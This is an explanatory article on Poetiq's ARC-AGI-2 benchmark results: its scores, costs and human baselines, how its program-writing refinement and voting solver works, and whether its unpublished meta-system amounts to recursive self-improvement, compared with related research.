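The claim became less accurate as it spread. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that Poetiq had enabled GPT-5.2 to beat the previous best score "by 16%". The increase was 16 percentage points, from 59% to 75%, whereas a 16% increase would have given only about 68%. The article also described ARC-AGI-2 as a test of 1,000 puzzles, which is the number in the public training set. Poetiq's score came from the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set.

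### Did Poetiq beat the human baseline?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, wrote on social media that Poetiq was "exceeding the human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 with gpt-5.2". Poetiq quoted the remark in its funding announcement. Blockchain News noted that the post gave no scores, methods or test settings. The result Brockman praised also advertised his company's new model.

The claim is reasonable if the baseline is the average person. ARC Prize's figure for the average person is 60%, and a score of 75% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about four points, so the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that ARC Prize does not make clear which puzzles the 60% covers. The ambiguity matters less because the evaluation sets are about equally hard for people. If the post's estimate of about 53% for the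 semi-private puzzles is right, people should score about the same on the public ones.

One of the human averages from Chollet and colleagues is exactly 75%, which would make the result a tie. According to the forum post, this number mostly reflects the large public training set, where the puzzles are easier. That makes it a poor comparison for a score on the evaluation puzzles.

The claim is false if the baseline is the 100% that ARC Prize lists for a human panel. Poetiq's system failed on about 30 of the 120 public puzzles, and at least two people had solved each of those. The people in the study also varied a lot in speed and accuracy, so many may have scored above 75% on the puzzles they tried.

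People may also have been at a disadvantage because they saw each puzzle for the first time, while GPT-5.2 might have been trained on the public puzzles or discussions of them. The verified 54% is less likely to be affected by this, but it is below ARC Prize's human average. ARC Prize had not verified Poetiq's higher score, which was clearly above that average.

The study also allows a rough cost comparison. People solved 8,277 test inputs over 515 sessions, and their fees and bonuses came to roughly $12 to $14 per solved test input. The verified Poetiq system cost $56.61 per solved puzzle, about four times as much, and the GPT-5.2 version cost slightly less than the people did. The human figure includes easier puzzles that were left out of the evaluation sets, so people would probably cost more on the puzzles Poetiq faced.

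### The Pareto frontier

Of the systems compared, Poetiq has the highest score and the highest cost, while Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest of both, at less than a dollar a puzzle. To show both measures, ARC Prize and Poetiq plot each system's accuracy against its cost.

One system dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on at least one of the two. Someone who cares only about accuracy and cost has no reason to choose a dominated system. The systems that no other system dominates make up the Pareto frontier. On the frontier, a more accurate system always costs more.

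In early December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Poetiq's Gemini version were all on the frontier, since each was more accurate than anything cheaper in the comparison. Deep Think was off the frontier because Poetiq's Gemini version was both more accurate and cheaper. Poetiq's Opus 4.5 version cost about twice as much as its Gemini version, so it was also off the frontier if it was no more accurate.

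A customer who sent a random 61% of the puzzles to Poetiq's system and the rest to Gemini 3 Pro could expect to match Deep Think's score of 45%. This would cost about $19 a puzzle, a quarter of Deep Think's cost.

Systems drop off the frontier quickly. In September 2025, Jeremy Berman's harness, which has an LLM write and improve instructions in plain English, scored 29.4% on the semi-private set for $3,648, or about $30.40 a puzzle. That is almost exactly what Poetiq's system cost per puzzle when it scored 54%. Eric Pang's harness, which builds up a library of small programs, scored 26% for $476, or about $4 a puzzle. By December, Gemini 3 Pro alone was more accurate and cheaper than both harnesses.

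Poetiq's verified system soon faced similar competition. According to the forum post, GPT-5.2 at the X-High setting scored 52.9% without a harness, at $1.90 a puzzle. Poetiq's 54% stayed on the frontier, but it was only about one puzzle better and cost 16 times as much. By then, the argument for paying for a harness depended on the GPT-5.2 version of Poetiq's system, whose score was unofficial.

Before Poetiq appeared, ARC Prize had found in an analysis of reasoning models that developers gain accuracy by stacking techniques, such as running several attempts and taking a vote, but that efficiency falls sharply as a result. It wants researchers to move the whole frontier towards human accuracy at human cost. Using much more computing to get a higher score is progress along the frontier, while getting a higher score at the same cost moves the frontier. Poetiq's verified result did some of each,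 since it extended the frontier to a higher score and displaced Deep Think from it.

### The cheap versions and the 12-model comparison

Poetiq's November release also included versions designed to be cheap. Poetiq reported that one, which used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, solved more than 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for less than one cent each.

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 by having an LLM write and revise thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. ARC Prize lists the cost as $40,000, or about $400 for each of the 100 puzzles. The price of a score in the low forties appears to have fallen by a factor of more than 40,000 in a year and a half, though the real fall was probably smaller because Poetiq used public puzzles and expected to do worse on hidden ones. Cheaper and better base models account for part of the fall.

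Poetiq also used ARC-AGI-1 to compare 12 base models. Testing a harness on many models is a good way to check whether it depends on the quirks of one, and Poetiq tells customers that its harness can work with any model. But the comparison has the same limits as the GPT-OSS result. ARC-AGI-1 is the easier benchmark, and models had more opportunity to learn its public puzzles. There is much less public evidence on different base models for ARC-AGI-2, where one result is verified and the others are Poetiq's own figures.

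### The reported $40,000

Poetiq spent "just $40K" to achieve its ARC-AGI-2 scores, according to Techmeme's *Poetiq, which leverages existing LLMs to create "expert agents" for specific tasks*, which summarises a report by Ian Krietzberg for the news site Puck. According to the report, Poetiq beat Anthropic and Google with six people.

The summary does not specify what the $40,000 paid for. It cannot sensibly include salaries, since six experienced researchers would cost far more over half a year. It most likely covers the model calls Poetiq made while developing and testing its system. At $30.57 a puzzle, it would pay for about 11 full runs on a set of 120 puzzles, or many more runs of a cheaper version. That is a believable budget, particularly as Baluja said the system produced its specialised ARC agents "in a matter of hours".

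The $40,000 figure is misleading as a comparison with Google, because Google paid to train Gemini 3 Pro, while Poetiq paid by the call to use the finished model. It is a fair indication of what it cost, excluding researchers' pay, to add 23 points to a model that could already solve 31% of the puzzles.

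## How does the published solver work?

Poetiq's solver has a base model write a short Python program for each puzzle. It runs the program on the puzzle's examples and, if any output is wrong, sends the mistakes back to the model for another try. Several of these loops can run in parallel, and the solver chooses which answers to submit by a vote among their results.

Anyone can use and adapt the code. Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025), the guide that comes with it, explains how to run it with paid access to Google's or OpenAI's models. The solver works only on ARC puzzles. According to The Decoder, when a critic raised this, Poetiq agreed that the solver is specialised but said the meta-system behind it is meant for general use.

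### Why the model writes a program

The solver could not check a grid that a model gave as its direct answer to a puzzle, because the solver does not have the correct output for the test input. Models do answer directly with a grid when ARC Prize tests them without a harness.

A program can be run on any input, so the solver can first run it on the example inputs and compare the results with the correct outputs, which come with the puzzle. The comparison is exact, and running a short program takes almost no computation compared with a call to the model.

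The alternative is to ask the model whether its own answer looks right. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which LLMs were unreliable at correcting themselves this way and sometimes made their answers worse. It also cites evidence that repeated repairs can damage a program even when the model gets real test results. A harness therefore needs to keep track of its best program so far, because the latest one may be worse.

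### One puzzle, from the first program to the repair

Here is a made-up puzzle, far easier than a real one:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Example 3          Test

0 3 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    4 0 0     0 0 0    0 6 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0    5 0 0  →  0 0 0    0 0 4  →  0 0 0    0 6 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0    0 0 0     5 0 0    0 0 0     4 0 4    0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

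The solver sends the puzzle to the base model and asks for a program. Suppose the model's first guess is that every coloured cell moves down one row. It might write this:

```python
def transform(grid):
    rows, cols = len(grid), len(grid[0])
    out = [[0] * cols for _ in range(rows)]
    for r in range(rows):
        for c in range(cols):
            if grid[r][c] != 0:
                out[min(r + 1, rows - 1)][c] = grid[r][c]
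    return out
```

The program starts with an empty grid the same size as the input. It copies each coloured cell from the input into this grid, one row lower. A coloured cell already in the bottom row stays there.

The solver runs this program on all three examples. In the table, slashes separate the rows of each grid.

| Example | Program's output | Correct output | Cells right |
|---|---|---|---|
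| 1 | 000 / 030 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 030 | 7 of 9 |
| 2 | 000 / 000 / 500 | 000 / 000 / 500 | 9 of 9 |
| 3 | 000 / 400 / 004 | 000 / 000 / 404 | 7 of 9 |

The program gets the second example right only because the 5 starts one row above the bottom. In the other two examples, a cell that starts in the top row stops in the middle.

The solver sends the program back to the model along with these mismatches. They make the mistake fairly easy to find: the coloured cells end up in the bottom row wherever they start. The model can repair the program by changing one line:

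```python
                out[rows - 1][c] = grid[r][c]
```

The new program reproduces all three examples, so the loop ends. This loop's answer is the program's output for the test input, a grid with a single 6 at the bottom of the middle column.

### When the loop stops

TechTalks describes a "Self-Auditing" feature, by which Poetiq's system monitors its own progress and decides when it has a satisfactory solution. The published solver decides when to stop by a fixed rule, without using the model's assessment of its answer. A loop stops when a program reproduces every example or when the loop reaches its iteration limit.

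The settings that Poetiq published on 20 November 2025 allow up to ten iterations. From the second iteration on, the model can get up to five of its earlier programs with the feedback on each, apparently arranged from worst to best. Including several failures helps keep the model from returning to a failed idea. A single request can take up to an hour, and a loop can continue after 15 requests time out on the same puzzle.

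If no program fits all the examples after ten iterations, the loop returns the one with the highest average partial score across the examples. The natural partial score for a grid is the share of correct cells. By that measure, the first program above scored 85%, with 23 of 27 cells correct.

A program that always returned an empty grid would also get 23 of 27, because most cells in these grids are empty. Many real puzzles have large empty backgrounds too, so a partial score is a rough guide to how close a program is to the right rule.

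The feedback has a similar weakness, since it shows the model which outputs are wrong but not which part of the rule is wrong. Qiu and colleagues make this criticism of ordinary refinement loops in general, and their own method gives the model a step-by-step record of how the program reached its result. The mismatches are enough in the small puzzle above, but when several rules interact, one early mistake can make most of the grid wrong and leave few clues to where it happened.

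There is some evidence that feedback matters less than one might expect. Moghe and Chin (2026) tested a similar loop in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, using DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, on 400 public puzzles. It solved 57.5% of them, and switching off the feedback from the examples lowered the score by only 0.75 percentage points. Their harness already wrote five programs for each puzzle, so a fresh program may often have worked as well as a repaired one. The result comes from an easier benchmark and a different model, so feedback could still help Poetiq's solver more.

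### Why a program that fits the examples can still be wrong

Suppose that whoever designed the small puzzle had falling blocks in mind. Each coloured cell drops until it hits the bottom or lands on another cell. The repaired program sends every cell to the bottom row instead. None of the examples has two coloured cells in the same column, so both rules fit all three, but they give different answers to the test:

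```
Test input     All to the bottom row     Falling and piling up

0 6 0          0 0 0                     0 0 0
0 6 0          0 0 0                     0 6 0
0 0 0          0 6 0                     0 6 0
```

The repaired program copies both 6s to the same place, so one of them disappears. The solver can't detect this error because it checks the program only against the examples, and the program gets all of them right.

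In the extreme case, a program could store the three example outputs and return the matching one for each input. It would fit every example but have nothing useful to return for the test. LLMs more often make subtler mistakes. Qiu and colleagues describe a program that should find everything reachable from a starting point in any number of steps, but counts only what is two steps away. The program runs as written, and examples where nothing is further away would not reveal the error.

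More examples weed out more wrong rules, but only if they differ in the right ways. Suppose 40% of the programs that a model writes have the right rule, and that a wrong program has a 30% chance of reproducing any one example. Among the programs that fit three examples, the share with the right rule would be

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.96

Now suppose the wrong programs go wrong only in unusual situations, such as two cells in one column, and reproduce each example 80% of the time. The share then falls to

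0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8³) ≈ 0.57

These figures are for a single program per puzzle. A refinement loop runs until a program fits, so each iteration is another chance to accept a wrong one.

Moghe and Chin chose among five candidate programs by how well each fitted the examples, and got about 95% of the score that a perfect choice among the same programs would have given them. Most of their failures came from puzzles where none of the candidates was right. Choosing this way could work less well on ARC-AGI-2, because its puzzles combine several rules and a program has more ways to be almost right.

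### Running several experts at once

Poetiq calls each loop an expert and offers three versions of the solver for Gemini 3, with one, two or eight experts. The name is a little misleading because the experts do not specialise. In the published settings, they all use the same base model, prompts and limits. The code contains three prompts for writing programs, but these settings use only the first.

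The experts' answers differ because an LLM picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so the same request can lead to quite different programs. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice favours the most likely tokens. Poetiq sets it to 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

The solver also shuffles the examples, since their order can affect what a model writes. A program's random choices start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same choices. Hale (2025) spaced the experts' seeds ten apart in the code for running them in parallel, which dates from 30 October. The first expert's seeds start at 0, the second's at 10 and the eighth's at 70. With ten iterations each, the eight experts use 80 different seeds, one per iteration. But a typical puzzle has three examples, which can be arranged in only six ways, so most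 of the variety has to come from the model itself.

The experts do not receive one another's programs, whereas Imbue (2026) built a solver that keeps a shared pool of programs and creates new ones by modifying the better ones. Separate experts cannot build on each other's progress, but their agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct, because they cannot all follow one expert's early mistake.

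Agreement is useful because there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of finding the right answer to a certain puzzle, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the eight find it is

1 − 0.7⁸ − 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.74

If the wrong answers are all different, two matching answers are enough to win a vote. Eight experts who are each right 30% of the time could then solve the puzzle about 74% of the time.

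The real gain is smaller because the experts share a base model and tend to make the same mistakes. If a puzzle's examples strongly suggest a wrong rule to Gemini 3 Pro, several experts may settle on it and outvote the one that got it right. A second attempt helps in that case.

### How the solver ranks the answers

When all the experts have finished, the solver groups them by their output for the test input. Two programs agree if they produce exactly the same grid, even if their code is quite different. According to Qiu and colleagues, an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle can have up to three test inputs. When a puzzle has more than one, programs belong to the same group only if they agree on all of them.

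Suppose the eight-expert version attempts the puzzle above, and its experts do much worse than Gemini 3 Pro really would. An expert passes if its program reproduces all three examples.

| Answer | Output for the test | Experts that pass | Experts that fail | Partial score of failing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to the bottom row | 000 / 000 / 060 | 3 | 0 | – |
| B: two 6s piled up | 000 / 060 / 060 | 1 | 1 | 85% |
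| C: input unchanged | 060 / 060 / 000 | 0 | 2 | 70% |
| D: empty grid | 000 / 000 / 000 | 0 | 1 | 85% |

The failing expert with answer B has the first program from earlier, which moves every cell down one row. That rule is wrong, and the program gets two examples wrong. But the 6s in the test input only need to move down one row, so the program gives the same answer as the one that piles them up.

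The solver then ranks the answers in these steps:

1. It separates the experts that pass from those that fail. Answer A has three passing votes and answer B has one.
2. It adds the votes of failing experts whose answers match a passing expert's. Answer B goes up to two votes.
3. It puts the answers that have at least one passing expert in order of votes: A with three, then B with two.
4. It puts the remaining answers in order of votes, and uses the partial score only to break ties. Answer C has two votes and D has one, so C comes first despite its lower partial score.

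The final order is A, B, C, D. The solver has two attempts, so it submits A and B. If the rule was about falling blocks, A is wrong but B is right, and the solver gets credit for the puzzle even though only two of the eight experts had the right answer.

This works because the solver lists one copy of each answer before it repeats any. If it listed every expert's answer, most popular first, A would fill the first three places and the second attempt would be wasted. Qiu and colleagues adopted this approach from Poetiq for their own solver, which runs eight searches in parallel.

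If all the passing experts agree, the solver uses its second attempt on the best answer from the failing ones. The programs behind that answer must have the wrong rule, since each got at least one example wrong. But submitting it carries no penalty, and a program with the wrong rule can still give the right test answer, as the one-row program did. If all eight experts give the same answer, the second attempt repeats it.

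### When do the failing experts' votes matter?

In the example, the extra vote for B makes no difference. B would have come second without it, and the order of the two attempts does not matter because either can earn the credit. Failing experts' votes can change the score in two situations. If fewer than two answers have a passing expert, those votes decide which of the other answers fill the remaining attempts. If three or more do, at least one has to be left out, and an extra vote can decide which.

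Suppose three experts pass with answer A, one passes with B and one passes with a new answer, E. One of the other three experts fails but also arrives at E. Its vote puts E ahead of B by two to one, so E becomes the second attempt. Without that vote, B and E would be tied, and the solver would choose whichever came from the expert earlier in its list. That choice would be arbitrary because the experts differ only in their seeds, so a failing program's vote, though weak evidence, is a better way to decide.

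Hale's code includes an option to break such ties by how many iterations the experts needed. An answer found on the first try may well be more reliable than one that took nine repairs. The option has a small bug, which has no effect with Poetiq's published settings because they leave the option off. According to a comment in the code, tied answers should be ordered from the fewest iterations to the most. But Python keeps tied items in their existing order even when it sorts from high to low, so with the option on, the tied answers that took the most iterations would come first.

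The code also keeps an older ranking method in which failing experts do not vote and only their partial scores count. This method would rank the empty grid, answer D, ahead of C. Neither is a good answer, but the example shows that relying on partial scores is risky, because a single program can score high by leaving most of the grid empty. Agreement between two experts on the same unusual grid is at least some evidence for that grid.

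### One attempt, two answers and a $30 bill

Poetiq has said that its system uses a single attempt and makes fewer than two requests to the model per puzzle on average. TechTalks repeated the request count in its article on the record ARC-AGI-2 entry, alongside the cost of $30.57 per puzzle. Both figures can apply to the same version of the solver only if each request was extraordinarily expensive.

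The settings give the range of requests for each version. The table leaves out retries after a failed request.

| Version | Experts | Fewest requests per puzzle | Most requests per puzzle | Most different answers to submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-a | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini-3-b | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Gemini-3-c | 8 | 8 | 80 | 2 |

Each expert makes at least one request per puzzle, so of the versions with one, two and eight experts, only the single-expert version can average fewer than two requests. It is also the only version that always makes a single attempt, because one expert returns one answer. The output file has room for two predictions per test input, but the second is useful only if there are at least two experts and they disagree.

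Even a single expert can average fewer than two requests only if it rarely gets stuck. Let f be the share of puzzles on which it never finds a program that fits the examples. It uses all ten requests on those puzzles and at least one on each of the others, so its average is at least

10f + 1 × (1 − f) = 1 + 9f

This is below two only if f is less than one ninth, or about 11%. The expert would have to fit the examples in at least 89% of puzzles, and nearly always on the first try. That is believable on ARC-AGI-1, where Poetiq reported scores near the ceiling. It is much less believable on ARC-AGI-2, where the verified system solved 54%, although some of its failures were probably programs that fitted the examples but had the wrong rule. The claim most likely refers to single-expert versions on ARC-AGI-1. A lower iteration limit could also make the claim easier to meet, because the solver would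 stop sooner on hard puzzles.

The $30.57 per puzzle comes from the verified ARC-AGI-2 run with Gemini 3 Pro. If the solver had made fewer than two requests per puzzle, each request would have cost more than $15. ARC Prize paid only $0.81 per puzzle to test Gemini 3 Pro alone.

If each of the solver's requests also cost about $0.81, $30.57 would pay for about 38 of them. Two experts can't make that many, but eight could by making just under five each. The real cost per request could be higher, since the model has to write a program and read up to five earlier ones. With two experts, however, each request would have to cost at least $1.53, because they can make only 20 requests per puzzle if both use all ten iterations. The verified run therefore probably used eight experts, but the cost alone does not rule out two.

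Poetiq changed the code and prompts for its later GPT-5.2 result, so the published Gemini 3 settings do not show how many experts or iterations that version used.

The solver uses one expert by default. Switching to eight takes a one-line change to the settings file and multiplies the number of requests by about eight, so running the larger version on all 120 public puzzles would probably cost thousands of dollars if costs are similar to those of the verified run.

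## What is the unpublished meta-system, and is it recursive self-improvement?

Poetiq published its solver for ARC puzzles, but not its meta-system, the software that it says designed the solver. In its funding announcement, Poetiq said it generates its agents "through recursive self-improvement", a process in which a system gets better at making further improvements.

Fischer told Lightcone that Poetiq had found a much faster and cheaper way to do this than anyone else had proposed, but declined to describe it. Fischer did say that the meta-system takes a hard problem, one that a model such as GPT-5.2 can't answer reliably alone, and produces a harness for it. Poetiq's researchers spend little time looking at the examples. The meta-system looks for cases where the model fails, and it can add material to the prompts or generate extra examples if that seems likely to help.

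### What Poetiq claims, and what outsiders can check

Poetiq says its meta-system chooses which models to call and which reasoning strategies to use, and writes the harness. It says adapting to ARC took hours and finished before Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 existed. The company also says the meta-system used only open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) for this work and was shown no ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

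| Claim | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| The solver scores well with Gemini 3 | Yes. ARC Prize ran it on hidden puzzles, and anyone can run it on public ones |
| The meta-system chose the strategies and wrote the harness | No. The finished code looks the same whoever or whatever wrote it |
| Adaptation took hours | No |
| Adaptation used only open-weight models | No |
| Adaptation came before Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 | Partly, from the date on the code |
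| The meta-system saw no ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | No, though it could not have memorised the hidden ones |

The oldest saved version of the solver's code is dated 30 October 2025, three weeks before Poetiq announced its results and before Google released Gemini 3 or OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The date fits Poetiq's account but is weak evidence for it. Git, which records versions of code, normally takes the date from the programmer's own computer, and the programmer can change it. Even a reliable date would show only that the code existed by then, and a team of engineers could have written it by hand.

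Fischer told Lightcone that the prompts did not read like a person's work and that one of the simple examples in them was wrong. Poetiq left the mistake in because it did not want to interfere with what the meta-system had produced. The prompts are public, so anyone can look for the mistake, but finding it would not prove that the meta-system wrote them, because people also make mistakes in examples. The story is more useful for showing how an automatic search that keeps whatever scores well can retain a wrong example, as long as the example does not lower the score.

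The released code also gives no example of the meta-system choosing between models, since all the experts use the same one. ARC Prize (2025) called Poetiq's entry a "refinement solution", which describes how the solver answers puzzles. ARC Prize did not test how Poetiq had built the solver. An outsider could check most of the remaining claims by watching the meta-system build a harness for a new benchmark, with a record of every model call.

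### How can software search for a better harness?

Published research makes the general idea believable. DSPy, a tool developed by Omar Khattab and colleagues, optimises prompts automatically. A programmer specifies the steps of a program that calls an LLM, each step's inputs and outputs, and how to score the result. DSPy then tries different instructions and worked examples in the prompts and keeps the ones that score best. GEPA, a later method, has an LLM read the records of earlier runs, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompts.

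*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes both methods as improving parts of a program whose overall structure a person has normally fixed. Fischer said that methods like GEPA bring some improvement, but far less than a system can gain from reasoning strategies written in code. To find those strategies automatically, the search must be able to rewrite the code as well as the prompts.

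A general version of such a search works like this:

1. Collect problems with known answers and set some of them aside. The rest are the development problems.
2. Write a simple starting harness and score it on the development problems.
3. Give an LLM the code of a good harness, its score and a record of its failures, and ask for a revised version.
4. Run the revised harness on the development problems.
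5. Keep the new version if its score and cost justify the change. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the time or money runs out.
7. Score the best harness on the problems set aside in step 1.

Lehmann and Vahdati write the central step as a formula, which in a slightly simplified form is

Hₜ₊₁ = U(M, Hₜ, Eₜ)

Here M is the base model, Hₜ is the harness after t revisions, and Eₜ is the record of how that harness did on the development problems. U is the improver, the procedure that uses all three to produce the next harness. M and U have no subscript because they stay the same.

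On ARC, the starting harness might prompt the model for the answer grid. After seeing many near misses, the LLM might propose having the model write a program instead. Later revisions might send the program's mistakes back to the model, then run eight loops and choose an answer by vote. A search like this could produce something close to Poetiq's solver, though Poetiq has not published the steps its meta-system took.

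The cost of such a search helps explain why Poetiq would use open-weight models for it. A search that tried 100 harnesses on 100 puzzles each would make 10,000 attempts. These would cost about $306,000 at the verified system's $30.57 per puzzle, but only $100 at one cent per puzzle, roughly what Poetiq reported for its cheapest ARC-AGI-1 version. Many attempts can run at the same time, so the search could plausibly finish in hours.

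### Why a rising score can mislead

A search that tries many harnesses will sometimes keep one that was just lucky. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated that if a search tries 99 changes that make no real difference and keeps each one that beats the best score so far, it will accept about four of them on average. The best score will end up about 2.5 standard errors above the starting score.

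Poetiq asks its clients for a few hundred examples. With 300 examples and a harness that solves half of them, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.029

so the imaginary gain would be about seven percentage points. This calculation assumes that luck affects each version independently. Real versions face the same examples, so their luck is partly shared and the imaginary gain is usually smaller. The problems set aside at the start protect against the error, because the search never uses them to choose between versions. Poetiq's score on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles gives similar protection, so there is good evidence that the finished solver works.

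Lehmann and Vahdati measured how much this matters. They had several commercial models build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Each model built a harness from scratch, saw how it did on five games and revised it twice without human help. The researchers did this 27 times and tested every version on 20 other games. They scored each game out of 100, based on how many levels the system completed and how few actions it needed compared with people.

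The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five development games but by only 2.8 points on the other 20. The 95% interval for the 2.8-point gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average gain on those games could be zero. Fifteen of the harnesses improved on the other games and twelve got worse. One revision raised a harness's score from 29 to 54, while another harness fell from 44 to 22 over its revisions.

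The models could have left a harness unchanged when the evidence for a change was weak, but they never did. If the researchers had kept whichever version scored best on the development games, the average gain on the other games would have been 4.5 points, and only five harnesses would have got worse. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Still, the gain suggests that the decision to keep or reject a revision (step 5 above) matters a lot.

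The study shows that LLMs can build working harnesses without help, which makes Poetiq's account more plausible in one respect. It also shows that automatic revision does not reliably improve a harness. But the study tested only two revisions, and Lehmann and Vahdati cite another method, RRSI, whose gains did carry over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds with strict rules for accepting changes. Poetiq has not disclosed how many rounds its meta-system runs or how it accepts changes, and these choices may largely determine how well the system works.

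### Programs that rewrite the improver

In the search above, the harness changes but the improver does not. The hundredth revision comes from the same procedure as the first. The Self-Taught Optimizer, developed by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, removes this restriction. Its improver is a short program that takes in another program, asks an LLM for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, the researchers can feed it its own code. In the notation above, U then gets a subscript too:

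Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ(M, Uₜ, Eₜ)

Here Eₜ records how well the improver has improved other programs. The base model M still does not change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tries to improve a coding agent, a harness that has an LLM write and edit software. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new versions on programming tasks and keeps a collection of versions to build on. A better coding agent should also be better at editing itself, so progress on the tasks could speed up later progress. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the change is beneficial. The Darwin version uses tests instead because such proofs are impractical for real software.

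A system that can edit its improver does not necessarily end up with a better one. Chen and colleagues report that *Self-Taught Optimizer* compared the original improver with the rewritten one on the same tasks and found mixed results. *Darwin Gödel Machine* compared a full run with one in which the improver stayed fixed. That comparison tests whether letting the improver change during a run helps, but not whether the final improver would beat the original from the same starting point.

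### Three things people call self-improvement

| What improves | How long the change lasts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Until the end of the task | Poetiq's published solver |
| The harness | For all later tasks | DSPy and GEPA; the meta-system, by Poetiq's account |
| The improver | For all later improvements | The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine; possibly the meta-system |

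Poetiq's solver improves one answer at a time and carries nothing over to the next puzzle. After solving 119 puzzles, it starts the 120th with the same prompts and code it used for the first.

If the meta-system works as Poetiq describes, it makes lasting improvements to harnesses, since the ARC harness it produces is then used on every ARC puzzle. The only public evidence is the finished harness and Poetiq's description of where it came from. Results on other kinds of problems are better evidence of the meta-system's general usefulness than the ARC code is.

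No public evidence shows whether the meta-system also improves itself. Fischer called it "a recursively self-improving system" and expected its progress to follow its own S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then leveling off. But he did not explain how much of its improvement comes from the meta-system itself and how much from engineers working on it. Poetiq also said it had incorporated GPT-5.2 immediately, but it is unclear whether the meta-system or a researcher did the work.

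### The case for Poetiq's use of the term

Recent researchers often define recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include harnesses, as in two 2026 papers whose definitions don't require new weights. *NeoHorse-1* applies the term to an AI system that repeatedly improves its model, its scaffold (another word for harness) or its improvement procedure. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* defines an AI system as a language model together with its harness. The system improves itself recursively if it modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the updated version to do later tasks and make further modifications.

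This is reasonable because what a user gets depends on the whole system, and a harness can make the same weights far more useful, as the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's 31% and Poetiq's 54% shows. It would be odd to count a small change to the weights as self-improvement but not a change to the code that had a larger effect.

Speed is another argument for working on the harness. Fischer said that most other approaches to recursive self-improvement require training a new LLM at every step, which takes months and hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that changes only the harness could complete many steps while a rival finishes one. If each step makes the next more effective, even small gains could add up quickly.

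### The case against it

The older meaning of "recursive self-improvement" is more demanding. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better and better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later used the term for improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Building a better ARC solver meets Yudkowsky's definition only if the meta-system also becomes better at building the next solver.

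It is hard to see how a better ARC solver could make Poetiq's meta-system better at improving things, because the solver only turns puzzles into grids. The link is clearer in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agent edits its own code, so becoming better at coding can make it better at improving itself. Poetiq's meta-system could work similarly if it optimises its own code as it does other harnesses, or if it learns from each problem how to approach the next. Poetiq has not published evidence that it does either.

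The base model's weights never change, so Poetiq's system can improve only part of itself. It still depends on Google, OpenAI and others for the model that does the reasoning. Anthropic uses a much stricter standard. It describes full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing its own successor without human help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. In June 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had achieved this. Poetiq's system does not meet this standard because its harnesses do not design new base models.

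The fixed weights are a weaker objection under the broader definitions. They limit how far the system can improve, but a recursive process can have a limit. A researcher who finds better ways to do research has improved as a researcher, even though their brain is much the same. The missing evidence about the improver is a more serious objection, because even the broader definitions require the updated system to produce further changes.

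Y Combinator, which invested in Poetiq, credits the company with "a recursive self-improvement system" in its summary of Fischer's interview, then says the interview covers the value of "automating prompt engineering". The second description is too narrow, because the system also writes code, but it would take much less evidence to support. "Automated harness design" would cover everything Poetiq has described without assuming that the meta-system itself gets better.

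Poetiq uses the term loosely, as do many researchers. Chen and colleagues examined 90 research papers that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 26 claimed that the improver had become better, and only four of those compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget. Most of the papers did test their final system beyond the tasks used for development. Poetiq likewise has a verified score for its solver but no comparable evidence for the process that produced it.

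### How well do models invent methods?

To keep improving over many rounds, an AI system probably has to invent new methods once it has used the obvious ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested this ability with a task called InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

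GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and only 15% was left after Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains from repeated runs. Even this improvement seems to have come from existing methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

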